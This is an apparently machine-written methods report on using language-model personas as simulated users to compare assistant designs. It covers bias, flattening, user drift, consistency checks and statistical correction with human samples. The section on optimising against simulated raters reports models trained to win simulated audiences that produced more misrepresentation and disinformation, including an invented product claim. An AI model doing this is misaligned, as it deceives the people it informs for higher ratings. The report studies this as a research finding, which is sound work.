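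GPT-4o could get the averages right because it favored many of the same qualities as people. Both were more likely to rank a model first if its replies were longer, more specific or more flattering, though models that behaved like a friend did less well with GPT-4o than with people. These shared preferences are enough to rank the models overall, but they don't show how one participant differs from another.

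### How the simulated users behaved

GPT-4o was also strongly biased towards whichever model came first. People ranked the model in the first position top 24.1% of the time and the one in the last position top 28.6% of the time, both close to the 25% expected by chance. The figures for GPT-4o were 33.8% and 15.0% when it read real transcripts, and 44.9% and 7.2% with its own conversations. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall scores, but it still added errors to individual rankings.

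The simulated conversations also covered different subjects from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to bring up general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real people did. The researchers measured how far apart each pair of users' messages were in meaning, and the distances between simulated users barely overlapped with the distances between people. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

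A language model then scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and needless agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Repeating details of their own profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

These differences affected the assistants' replies, which scored 0.41 points higher for flattery, 0.85 higher for specificity and 1.25 higher for taking a clear position instead of hedging when the users were simulated. The last increase matters a great deal to the agency because its definition of caution includes hedging. If simulated applicants get bolder answers from both designs, the agency will be rating answers that real applicants would not have received. It can avoid this by having the designs answer real questions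 from its helpline records.

The differences may also grow as a conversation continues. In real conversations, a flattering message from the user tended to make the assistant's next reply more flattering, and the reverse was also true. With simulated users, a more flattering message was followed by a less flattering reply. Real users are therefore even more necessary for testing how an assistant behaves after twenty turns than for testing its first answer.

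Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was already an old model in 2026, and they describe their method of giving it a written persona as relatively naive. Their figures therefore measure how well a common approach works rather than the best that simulation can achieve.

### Adding much more information about each person

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives a detailed record of a real person and answers as that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. These people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

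| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, where distance is divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Random numbers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers.

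The full record improved the correlation but not the accuracy. For example, suppose two applicants aged 58 would rate design B 4 and 8. Personas given only the applicants' demographics both rate it 6, so each is off by two points. Twins given the full record rate it 6 and 10, so each is also off by two points, but they put the applicants in the right order.

The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as precise as asking ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. The highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

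Some of the errors had a consistent direction. Twins were more accepting than people of algorithms in hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Simulated applicants may therefore be too favourable to any AI assistant, which would affect the agency's estimate of design B's rating more than its comparison of A and B. Twins also knew more than people and tended to answer factual questions perfectly. A simulated applicant who already understands deductibles may find a brief, confident answer sufficient when a real applicant would not understand it, and that would bias the comparison itself.

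The correlation was higher for outcomes about thinking skills, personality and people's dealings with technology. It was lower for politics, for positive or negative evaluations, and where some answers were more socially acceptable than others. An evaluation of an insurance assistant involves both technology and positive or negative judgments, so it belongs to both groups.

### The lookup table

Chen and colleagues compared language models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with each combination of demographic traits. On ten questions about Americans' social attitudes, the best language models were only as accurate as the table. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not remove the gap.

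The table had an advantage because it was built from real answers to the same questions. A team that could build such a table for its own question would have little need for a simulation. But the result shows that a model adds little when its persona contains only demographics.

### Measuring flattening and stereotyping

A simulation can flatten and stereotype people at the same time. Flattening makes people within a group too similar, while stereotyping exaggerates the differences between groups.

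The usual measure of flattening is the standard deviation of simulated answers divided by that of real ones. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little. Peng and colleagues found too little variation in 154 of their 164 outcomes. But they measured variation across the whole sample, so their ratios don't show how much of the loss occurred within groups.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured how often two members of the same demographic group gave the same answer. They used a Korean survey question that allowed two choices and grouped people by sex, age band, education and region. Two real people from the same group picked the same pair of options 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two personas.

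A ratio near 1 is not enough to show that a simulation is realistic, since random answers also vary a lot. Increasing a model's randomness can bring the ratio close to 1 without making any simulated person more like a real one.

For stereotyping, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of variance that group membership explains,

share explained = variance between group averages / total variance

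and compare this share in simulated and real answers. Their result on political leaning and confidence in banks, which showed models relying far too much on demographics, comes from this measure. For answers that have no natural numeric values, they used Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, and found the same distortion.

Flattening alone can raise this measure. Suppose real applicants' ratings of design A average 7.2 in one age group and 6.8 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The variance between the averages is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total variance is 4.04, so age explains 1% of the variance. Suppose simulated applicants have the same two averages but a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group. The total variance falls to 0.29, and age explains 14% of it. Age predicts a simulated applicant's rating much better than a real one's, even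 though the difference between the group averages is the same.

A team should therefore report the gap between the groups as well. In Chen and colleagues' test, the simulated gaps were two to four times too large. A team using the simulated answers to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the questions about values, the models also produced a difference between groups where real people had none.

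An exaggerated gap between groups could mislead the agency on some decisions but not others. With varied preferences, design A led by 0.20 points among older applicants and trailed by 0.14 among younger ones. If a simulation got the average right but tripled the gap between the groups, A would lead by 0.54 and trail by 0.48. The overall lead of 0.03 would not change, so the agency would still choose the right design, but it might wrongly decide that each age group needs its own assistant.

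Another test of stereotyping compares a detailed simulation with simpler ones and with the real person. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peng and colleagues' twins differed by 0.132 from personas with only demographics, by 0.175 from GPT-4.1 with no persona, and by 0.252 from the actual people. The researchers conclude that the twins relied on demographics rather than the rest of the record. This is plausible, but the test is somewhat unfair. People's answers contain chance variation that no program could predict, while two sets of answers from the same model share its tendencies. Even a good twin might therefore be closer to another simulation than to the person. A fairer test would also measure how closely people's answers match their own earlier ones.

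### Groups and whole populations

The agency needs group averages, so poor predictions of individuals don't necessarily rule out simulation. But recent evidence on how well simulation predicts group averages is mixed at best.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. Like the lookup table, the average had the advantage of being calculated from real answers. But the models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and they exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others.

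Ratto also found that models were less accurate for people with little education, low incomes or no work, who are likely to make up much of the agency's population. The models also erased differences in how easily groups could get services. For instance, if older applicants struggle to reach the helpline, simulated older applicants may not, and so might underrate an assistant that saves them the call.

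Pew Research Center tested simulated surveys that used digital twins. The surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The same surveys therefore showed signs of both stereotyping and flattening. Pew had already noted that earlier studies, including some of its own, found that AI estimates understated disagreement and represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

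The survey company Verasight found that accuracy depended heavily on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes a system of simulated respondents that came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help.

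When Verasight increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come from chance, ten times as many respondents would have cut it by about two thirds. The agency likewise cannot remove a bias in its simulated ratings by generating more of them. Verasight sells surveys of human panels, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but Pew and several academic groups reached similar conclusions.

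SimBench, a broader benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human responses, supports the same conclusion. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100.

### Interviews and other favourable evidence

Detailed personal data worked much better in another study. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games, then did both again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant. The table shows how often it gave the participant's exact answer to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The model had not seen these answers.

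| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, much as in the lookup-table study. But predictions from the interview and survey together closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' consistency with their own answers. Accuracy was still 67.1% with only a random fifth of the two-hour interview.

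Claude matched the 72.6% accuracy of a conventional statistical method that used demographics and survey answers. The conventional method had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, while Claude had seen none of them. Not needing such answers is an advantage for a team whose question is new.

The additional information also reduced flattening and stereotyping.

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
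|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in an average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real ones | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Given only demographics, Claude agreed with the participant 61% of the time and with a version of itself that knew nothing about the participant 75% of the time. Given the interview and survey, it agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with the uninformed version 64% of the time. This reverses the pattern that Peng and colleagues found. The accuracy gap between groups with different education levels also fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

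Differences in the models and measures could help explain why these results are so much better than those for digital twins, but the questions may matter even more. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, which people also talk about when they tell an interviewer their life story. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, tested twins on new studies with unfamiliar material.

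The economic games support this explanation. When participants decided how to share money or whether to trust a partner, the interview and survey predicted their choices no better than demographics did, and no version of Claude did better than predicting the average choice. Someone's life story may reveal whether they go to church but not how much they would give a stranger. It also may not reveal how much hedging they would tolerate from an assistant, unless the interviewer asks. The agency could ask applicants about this in an interview, but if it were already interviewing them, it could show them both designs instead.

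Anthis and colleagues argue that weaknesses such as bias and lack of diversity are tractable, and that simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. Park and colleagues' results partly support their view, since better data roughly halved most of the distortions without any change to the model. The remaining distortions are large enough to mislead a study that depends on small differences.

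Critics may also expect too much of simulations if they treat human samples as a perfect standard. A study by London School of Economics researchers, backed by a synthetic-data firm, found that human panels disagreed widely with one another. The firm would benefit from the finding, but the point is sound. If two human panels differ by six percentage points on a question, a simulated panel that is six points from one of them has not necessarily failed. A fair study would therefore compare the simulation with at least two human samples. Even if those samples agree, both could be wrong because they missed the same people.

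### Simulated discussion

Some teams want to know how people's views would change after they heard from others. For example, the agency might ask simulated applicants to discuss both designs before rating them. Jang and colleagues used six models to test whether this works. Several of the models were released in 2026, so outdated technology cannot explain the results.

They first compared 640 Korean personas with national surveys on eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. The average gap for a demographic group was 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a position more than another did, the personas matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in ten. Without any persona, the main model was off by 41 points. Adding four demographic traits reduced this to 30, but a full life description didn't reduce it further.

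The researchers then put personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of discussion. The discussions looked convincing, with personas respectfully answering one another's points, and 35 to 50% of the personas changed sides. But when each persona wrote its contributions without seeing anyone else's, the groups' final positions were nearly the same on average in five of the six models, so most of the movement did not depend on what the others had written. A one-line reminder of their starting positions also sharply reduced the number of personas that changed sides.

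Jang and colleagues tested personas against a real deliberative poll, in which citizens answer a survey, discuss the issue and answer again. The poll was held in South Korea in 2017 and concerned two nuclear reactors. The researchers built the personas from the first survey records of 498 respondents and simulated discussions among them on the same issue. The personas reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

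The simulated discussions did produce varied arguments for both sides, and Jang and colleagues suggest using such discussions to generate arguments. A list of objections to design B could help the agency even if it doesn't show how many applicants share them. The agency can judge each objection on its merits, which it can't do with a simulated vote.

### When simulations come close

Simulated raters match real people better on familiar questions, probably because the models' training data shows how people answer them. Verasight's results fit this pattern, as does a finding in Peng and colleagues' study about the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. A good match on a famous question is therefore weak evidence of a good match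 on a new one, such as the agency's question about caution.

Group averages are easier to predict than individual answers, because errors that differ from person to person cancel out. Errors that all the simulated people share don't cancel out, which is why the Korean personas could be 29 points off even in group averages. GPT-4o's task in PRISM-X was easier than estimating how many people hold an opinion, because it only had to compare conversations whose differences were visible in the text, and people rewarded many of the same features. The agency's comparison of two designs is more like this task than like a poll.

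Rich personal data helps when it covers the subject of the question. For each simulated applicant, the agency has demographics and a sampled level of caution. This is closer to the data used for the weaker versions in these studies than to a two-hour interview.

In PRISM-X, people's ratings of the two models that GPT-4o put in the wrong order were 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The agency's designs are 0.03 points apart on a 10-point scale, a much smaller share of the range, so even a simulation as good as the one in PRISM-X could not be trusted to choose between them.

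## Checking whether the conclusion survives other assumptions

Without ratings from applicants, the agency can't measure how wrong its simulation is. It can still check whether the simulated ratings contradict one another and find out which assumptions would have to change for design B to win.

### Quality checks that need little or no human data

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that a team can run before paying for a large human sample.

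**Logical consistency.** The team asks the model for the opinion of each group and of the average person. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women rate it at 4, an average of 5 is impossible, because a population's mean cannot lie outside the means of its parts. For each claim, the ratings should satisfy

average = *q* × men + (1 − *q*) × women

for some *q* between 0 and 1. The weak version of the check lets *q* differ from claim to claim. The strong version requires one *q* for all claims on a topic, since the mix of men and women in a population doesn't depend on the claim.

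The team checks whether simulated differences between groups match what anyone who knows the subject would expect. For example, men and women should agree that "A circle is round" harms nobody, but they should differ on claims about abortion. Where nobody is sure what difference to expect, a small survey can provide an answer.

None of the nine models that Neumann and colleagues tested passed both checks. They report logical consistency for 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt. The average could plausibly have fallen between the two groups for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of these combinations, and only 19 were compatible with a fixed *q*. On the second check, three versions of GPT-3.5 produced a gender gap on both abortion and the harmless claims, while GPT-4 produced almost none on either. The results in these obvious cases were informative about the other cases. Compared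 with about 1,600 human ratings, the GPT-3.5 models tended to exaggerate gender differences on less divisive topics, and the other models tended to understate them on divisive ones.

An earlier version of the paper, *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025), covered seven models, and none passed. It also had a third check, which tested whether answers stay the same when a developer updates the model. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, simulated men's ratings of abortion claims changed by 1.25 points on the six-point scale, and simulated women's changed by 0.11. The update therefore changed the difference between the groups as well as the overall level of the ratings.

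The checks can be too strict. If simulated men give a claim 3.0, women 3.1 and the average person 3.2, the model fails on that claim because the average is a tenth of a point too high. GPT-4.1 failed on the harmless claims with a gap of only 0.12. The agency should decide in advance how large an inconsistency would matter. The checks can also be too lenient, since simulated raters who give everything a 7 are perfectly consistent.

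The agency can easily run the consistency check. Half of its applicants are in each age group, so the rating for all applicants should lie midway between the two groups' ratings. The agency can also add cases where the expected result is obvious. A wrong helpline number should lower both groups' ratings, and the two groups' ratings should be similar for a question about opening hours.

### Answers that look plausible but lack human structure

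Simulated answers can each look reasonable but not fit together the way real people's answers do. *Plausible but Not Valid*, published in August 2026, compared answers simulated by 37 models with the answers 263 Lithuanian employees gave to 68 questions about their work. The models received the employees' profiles but not their answers. The researchers scored each set of simulated answers from 0 to 1 on how well it preserved features of the real data, such as how often each answer occurred and the correlations between answers.

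The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 people being simulated scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces how often each answer occurs and which answers go together, scored 0.82. It had the advantage of being fitted to other employees' answers to the same questions, but it used no information about what the questions meant.

The simulated answers were too coherent. For example, a standard test of whether a questionnaire can tell related traits apart failed for 67% of trait pairs in the simulated data and 33% in the human data. The simulated data also showed significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the real data had none. Averaging all the models' answers gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because averaging removed the differences between people.

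People are often less consistent than simulated respondents. *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, whose authors work for a company that sells synthetic research, reports that people gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, and that seven of nine models were more consistent. In another task, respondents rated how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75% or more of scientists agreed with it. About 48% of people lowered their belief at some point as the agreement rose, but no simulated respondent did. The agency should therefore require consistency in group averages, which are bound by arithmetic, but not in individual applicants' answers.

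Two versions of these tests need no human data. The agency can ask simulated applicants to rate clarity, trustworthiness and caution separately. If the three ratings almost always rise and fall together, they probably reflect a single overall impression. The agency can also change only the age in a persona and rerun the rating. Since the persona already states a level of caution drawn for that age group, a large shift in the rating would suggest that the simulation is counting age twice.

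### Finding the break-even point

Suppose the simulation passes these checks. The agency's result still depends on numbers that it has partly guessed.

Assume that caution matters only on medical worries, which make up 0.38 of older applicants' questions and 0.14 of younger applicants'. With each group at its average preference, design A costs

½ × (0.38 × 0.45 + 0.14 × 0.50) = 0.12

rating points per question, and design B costs

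½ × (0.38 × 0.75 + 0.14 × 0.30) = 0.16

so A leads by about 0.04. A *break-even analysis* changes one assumption at a time until the lead disappears. In each group, the less suitable design is 10 points further from the preferred caution than the other, so its disadvantage equals the group's sensitivity per 10 points. If *s* is the younger group's sensitivity, the designs tie when

0.38 × 0.30 = 0.14 × *s*

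which gives an *s* of about 0.81. The agency assumed 0.2, so B overtakes A only if younger applicants are about four times as sensitive as assumed.

Most of this margin comes from the topic shares. If both groups asked medical questions equally often, the shares would cancel and the threshold would be 0.30. With the heavier Dirichlet weight of 100 from the section on topics, the shares are 0.27 and 0.18, and the threshold is 0.45.

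The same calculation works for the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Value used | B wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants' sensitivity, per 10 points | 0.20 | above 0.81 |
| Older applicants' sensitivity, per 10 points | 0.30 | below 0.07 |
| Medical share of younger applicants' questions | 0.14 | above 0.57 |
| Medical share of older applicants' questions | 0.38 | below 0.09 |
| Older applicants' average preferred caution | 65 | below 61.2 |
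| Younger applicants' average preferred caution | 55 | (no value is enough) |
| Share of applicants who are 50 or over | 0.50 | below 0.20 |

The conclusion survives large errors in the sensitivities, although these looked like the weakest numbers because the agency borrowed them from another study. An error of four points in the estimate of older applicants' preferred caution would overturn it, and that estimate has a standard error of 2.8. If the agency can ask older applicants only one question, it should ask how much caution they want.

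The conclusion also depends on the estimand. Under the usage figures assumed earlier, older people's answers get only a quarter of the weight if the agency counts every question once instead of every applicant once. A's lead then falls below 0.01, and B wins if younger applicants' sensitivity exceeds 0.27.

### Varying all the assumptions together

Changing one number at a time misses combinations of smaller errors. If both groups want 3.5 points less caution than estimated, for example, B wins, although neither error would be enough alone. The agency can instead draw a complete set of assumptions many times:

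1. Draw each group's topic shares from its updated Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw each group's average preference from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.8.
3. Draw each sensitivity with a standard deviation of 0.108, the figure for a slope borrowed from another task, and redraw any negative value.
4. Calculate *θ* and record which design wins.

Each set of draws is one plausible world. The table gives the approximate share of worlds in which A wins.

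| What varies | A wins |
|---|---|
| Topic shares only | more than 99.9% |
| Sensitivities only | 98% |
| Preferences only | 90% |
| All three | 86% |

Design A wins in 86% of these worlds and design B in the other 14%. If each question counts once, A's share falls to just over 60%. The agency should also report the size of the lead. When individual preferences vary around the group averages, the two designs differ by less than a tenth of a rating point in nearly all of these worlds.

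These draws treat the errors as independent, which they may not be. If the program that scores caution rates every reply too high, it shifts both groups' estimated preferences in the same direction. If the preference errors are fully shared and nothing else varies, A's share falls from 90% to 86%. A shared error in the sensitivities changes the size of A's lead but not its sign.

The 86% is the share of worlds within the agency's ranges in which A wins, not the probability that A is better. All of those worlds use the same rating formula. If A's additional caveats also made its answers slightly tedious, lowering its rating by 0.05 points on every question, B would win at the central estimates. The agency should therefore rerun the analysis with other formulas, such as one in which ratings drop suddenly below a threshold.

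### Why a simulated comparison is not a randomised experiment

Comparing the designs raises another problem if a language model generates the ratings. In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to designs at random, so the two groups are alike on average. In a simulation, the raters may differ between designs even when the same persona rates both, although using one persona seems to match them more closely than randomisation does. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that identical personas can come to represent different people once the conversation starts.

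A persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in its prompt, including the assistant's replies. Lin and colleagues give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. A real man's fitness would not depend on which coach he had just met, but the simulated man's might. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may continue as a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may continue as someone less active.

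In symbols, let *x* be a type of person, *L* the persona and *a* the design. A randomised experiment estimates

Σ (mean rating of *a* by type *x*) × P(*x* | *L*)

while the simulation produces

Σ (mean rating of *a* by type *x*) × P(*x* | *L*, *a*)

where the sums run over all types. In the second expression, the mix of people depends on the design. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*.

Suppose anxious applicants rate any assistant at 6 and calm ones rate any assistant at 8, so the design doesn't affect anyone's rating. If design A's warnings cause the model to play an anxious applicant 60% of the time, and design B's directness causes it to play one 40% of the time, A averages 6.8 and B averages 7.2. B appears to be 0.4 points better, which is about ten times the lead the agency is trying to measure.

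To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use *negative controls*, characteristics that the treatment can't change. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about citizenship, race or political party, and compare the answers under the two treatments. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. In the example of the anxious applicants, it would be 0.2. Even without drift, chance usually makes it greater than zero, so the agency should also compare two batches of conversations with the same design.

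They tested this in an opinion survey, where a leading statement preceded the question, and in conversations with an assistant that praised or criticized a book or film. For most models, the answers to the control questions differed between treatments. These treatments differed from each other much more than two levels of caution do, so drift between A and B may be smaller.

The remedy is to specify more about the simulated person in advance. Lin and colleagues ask simulated users for further characteristics under both treatments, pick one set of answers at random, add it to the persona for both, and repeat. The choice of characteristics matters more than the number. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models, while adding religion and questions closely related to the topic reduced it. For the agency, the useful details are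 probably the applicant's health, past trouble with claims and experience of insurance.

Added detail cannot remove drift completely, because some characteristics always remain unspecified. In the assistant conversations, it made little difference for one model. Each fixed detail can also make the simulated population less varied. A control question will not reveal the drift if it is unrelated to the drifting characteristic. The explicit rating equation avoids drift because the program draws an applicant once and uses the same numbers for both designs. If the equation and the language model rank the designs differently, the agency should therefore investigate.

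Even a realistic simulated population can misestimate the difference between designs. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. On a 100-point scale, three small LLMs missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points, and ordinary regressions missed them by 23 to 24. But the LLMs missed the messages' effects by about 9 points, while the regressions missed them by about 4. Across countries, the errors in answers and in effects were barely correlated (0.10).

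### Simulated users who push back differently

When simulated applicants also write their side of the conversation, their reactions to the assistant can distort the comparison. Under a cautious design, the assistant will more often question what an applicant says. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used models to write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs.

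| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant correct and 49% if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, refuted it.

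Part of the gap depends on definitions, because Luna often answered a challenge with "I meant…", and in about half of those messages it was insisting in other words. The challenges were also unusually clear, and language models did the labelling. Two Claude models changed their behaviour between endorsements and challenges about as much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its level of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it respond to the assistant's stance. The agency therefore can't assume that a simulator with a realistic amount of pushback will react realistically to a change in design.

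### Freedom in choosing the model and prompt

A team can often get a different answer by changing the simulation's settings. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the demographics in the prompt and the grouping of questions. The correlation between the questionnaires was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The most accurate configuration gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

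Some of this spread would occur with people too. When Cummins split the 85 participants in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about the size of the simulations' errors. A larger test, which repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' original work on silicon samples, is more worrying. Cummins used 500 survey respondents and 66 configurations. Across the 53 configurations that gave usable results, the agreement between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study.

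No configuration was best at everything. Li and Ji picked the prompt whose simulated answers were closest to those of real people who had seen no climate message, but this prompt made the estimated effects of the messages worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Another prompt, which the same criterion did not consistently favour, improved the estimates in eight of nine.

When the agency settles on its main configuration, it should also list reasonable alternatives, then run them all. Three models, two persona formats, two rating scales and two ways of asking about caution make 24 runs. A *specification curve*, which plots the 24 estimates of *θ* in order of size, lets readers see whether A wins in 23 runs or 13. Because models share training data and tendencies, the runs are not independent, and even agreement across all 24 could reflect a common error.

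### Optimising against simulated raters

When a team uses its simulated raters to improve a product, repeated testing exaggerates progress even if nothing improves. Suppose the agency writes 20 equally good versions of its assistant, and chance errors in their simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, the highest-rated version will appear 0.19 points better than it is.

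Systematic optimisation can also make a product worse in ways the raters don't penalise. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 personas chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The figures below are for a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

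| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell. But the raters couldn't reward accuracy, because they saw the messages without the facts behind them.

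Using real raters doesn't necessarily correct this. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of cases. A higher rating from applicants likewise wouldn't prove that an answer about their coverage was true.

If the agency repeatedly revised design B to please its simulated applicants, the assistant might learn to promise coverage that the plan doesn't provide. The agency should check every version against the plan's rules and reject any that makes more errors, whatever its rating. It should also build a second set of simulated raters on a different model and use them only to compare the finished version with the original.

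## Correcting simulated ratings with a small human sample

Suppose the agency now runs a pilot and collects ratings from 200 applicants. It can then use statistical calibration, the approach that can support a confirmatory claim.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many simulated ratings with a few human ones. Call an applicant reading a particular answer a case. To estimate an average rating, the agency takes four steps:

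1. Generate simulated ratings for a large number of cases and average them.
2. Collect human ratings for a small random sample of cases, and generate simulated ratings for the same cases.
3. Subtract the simulated rating from the human rating in each of these cases, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the average from step 1.

In symbols, the corrected estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

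where *f* is a simulated rating, *Y* a human rating, *N* the number of cases in the large set and *n* the number in the small sample.

Suppose 10,000 simulated ratings of design A average 3.80 on a five-point scale. In the 200 pilot cases, applicants' ratings average 3.35 and the simulated ratings average 3.75. Adding the average difference, −0.40, to 3.80 gives a corrected estimate of 3.40.

The same sum can be written as 3.35 + (3.80 − 3.75). The agency starts from the human average and adds 0.05, because the pilot happened to include cases with slightly lower simulated ratings than usual. If every simulated rating were a point higher, the result would still be 3.40. A biased prediction can therefore be useful if correlated with the true answer, as Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*.

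The variance of the estimate has one part for each set of cases:

σ_f²/*N* + σ_d²/*n*

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the simulated ratings and σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, the variance is 0.36/10,000 + 0.81/200, and the standard error is 0.064. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, using them alone would give a standard error of 0.071. The correction therefore makes the 200 human ratings as informative as about 245 would be without it.

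Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences, so generating a million simulated ratings would hardly reduce it. The formula assumes that the differences are independent. If ten people had rated 20 answers each, and a fifth of the variance in the differences came from some people rating more harshly than others, the standard error would be about 0.14.

The agency needs different ratings to improve its prompt or train its model. If it reused these 200, the simulation would look more accurate in the pilot than elsewhere. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested how to divide 1,000 human responses between training and correction. The error was smallest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

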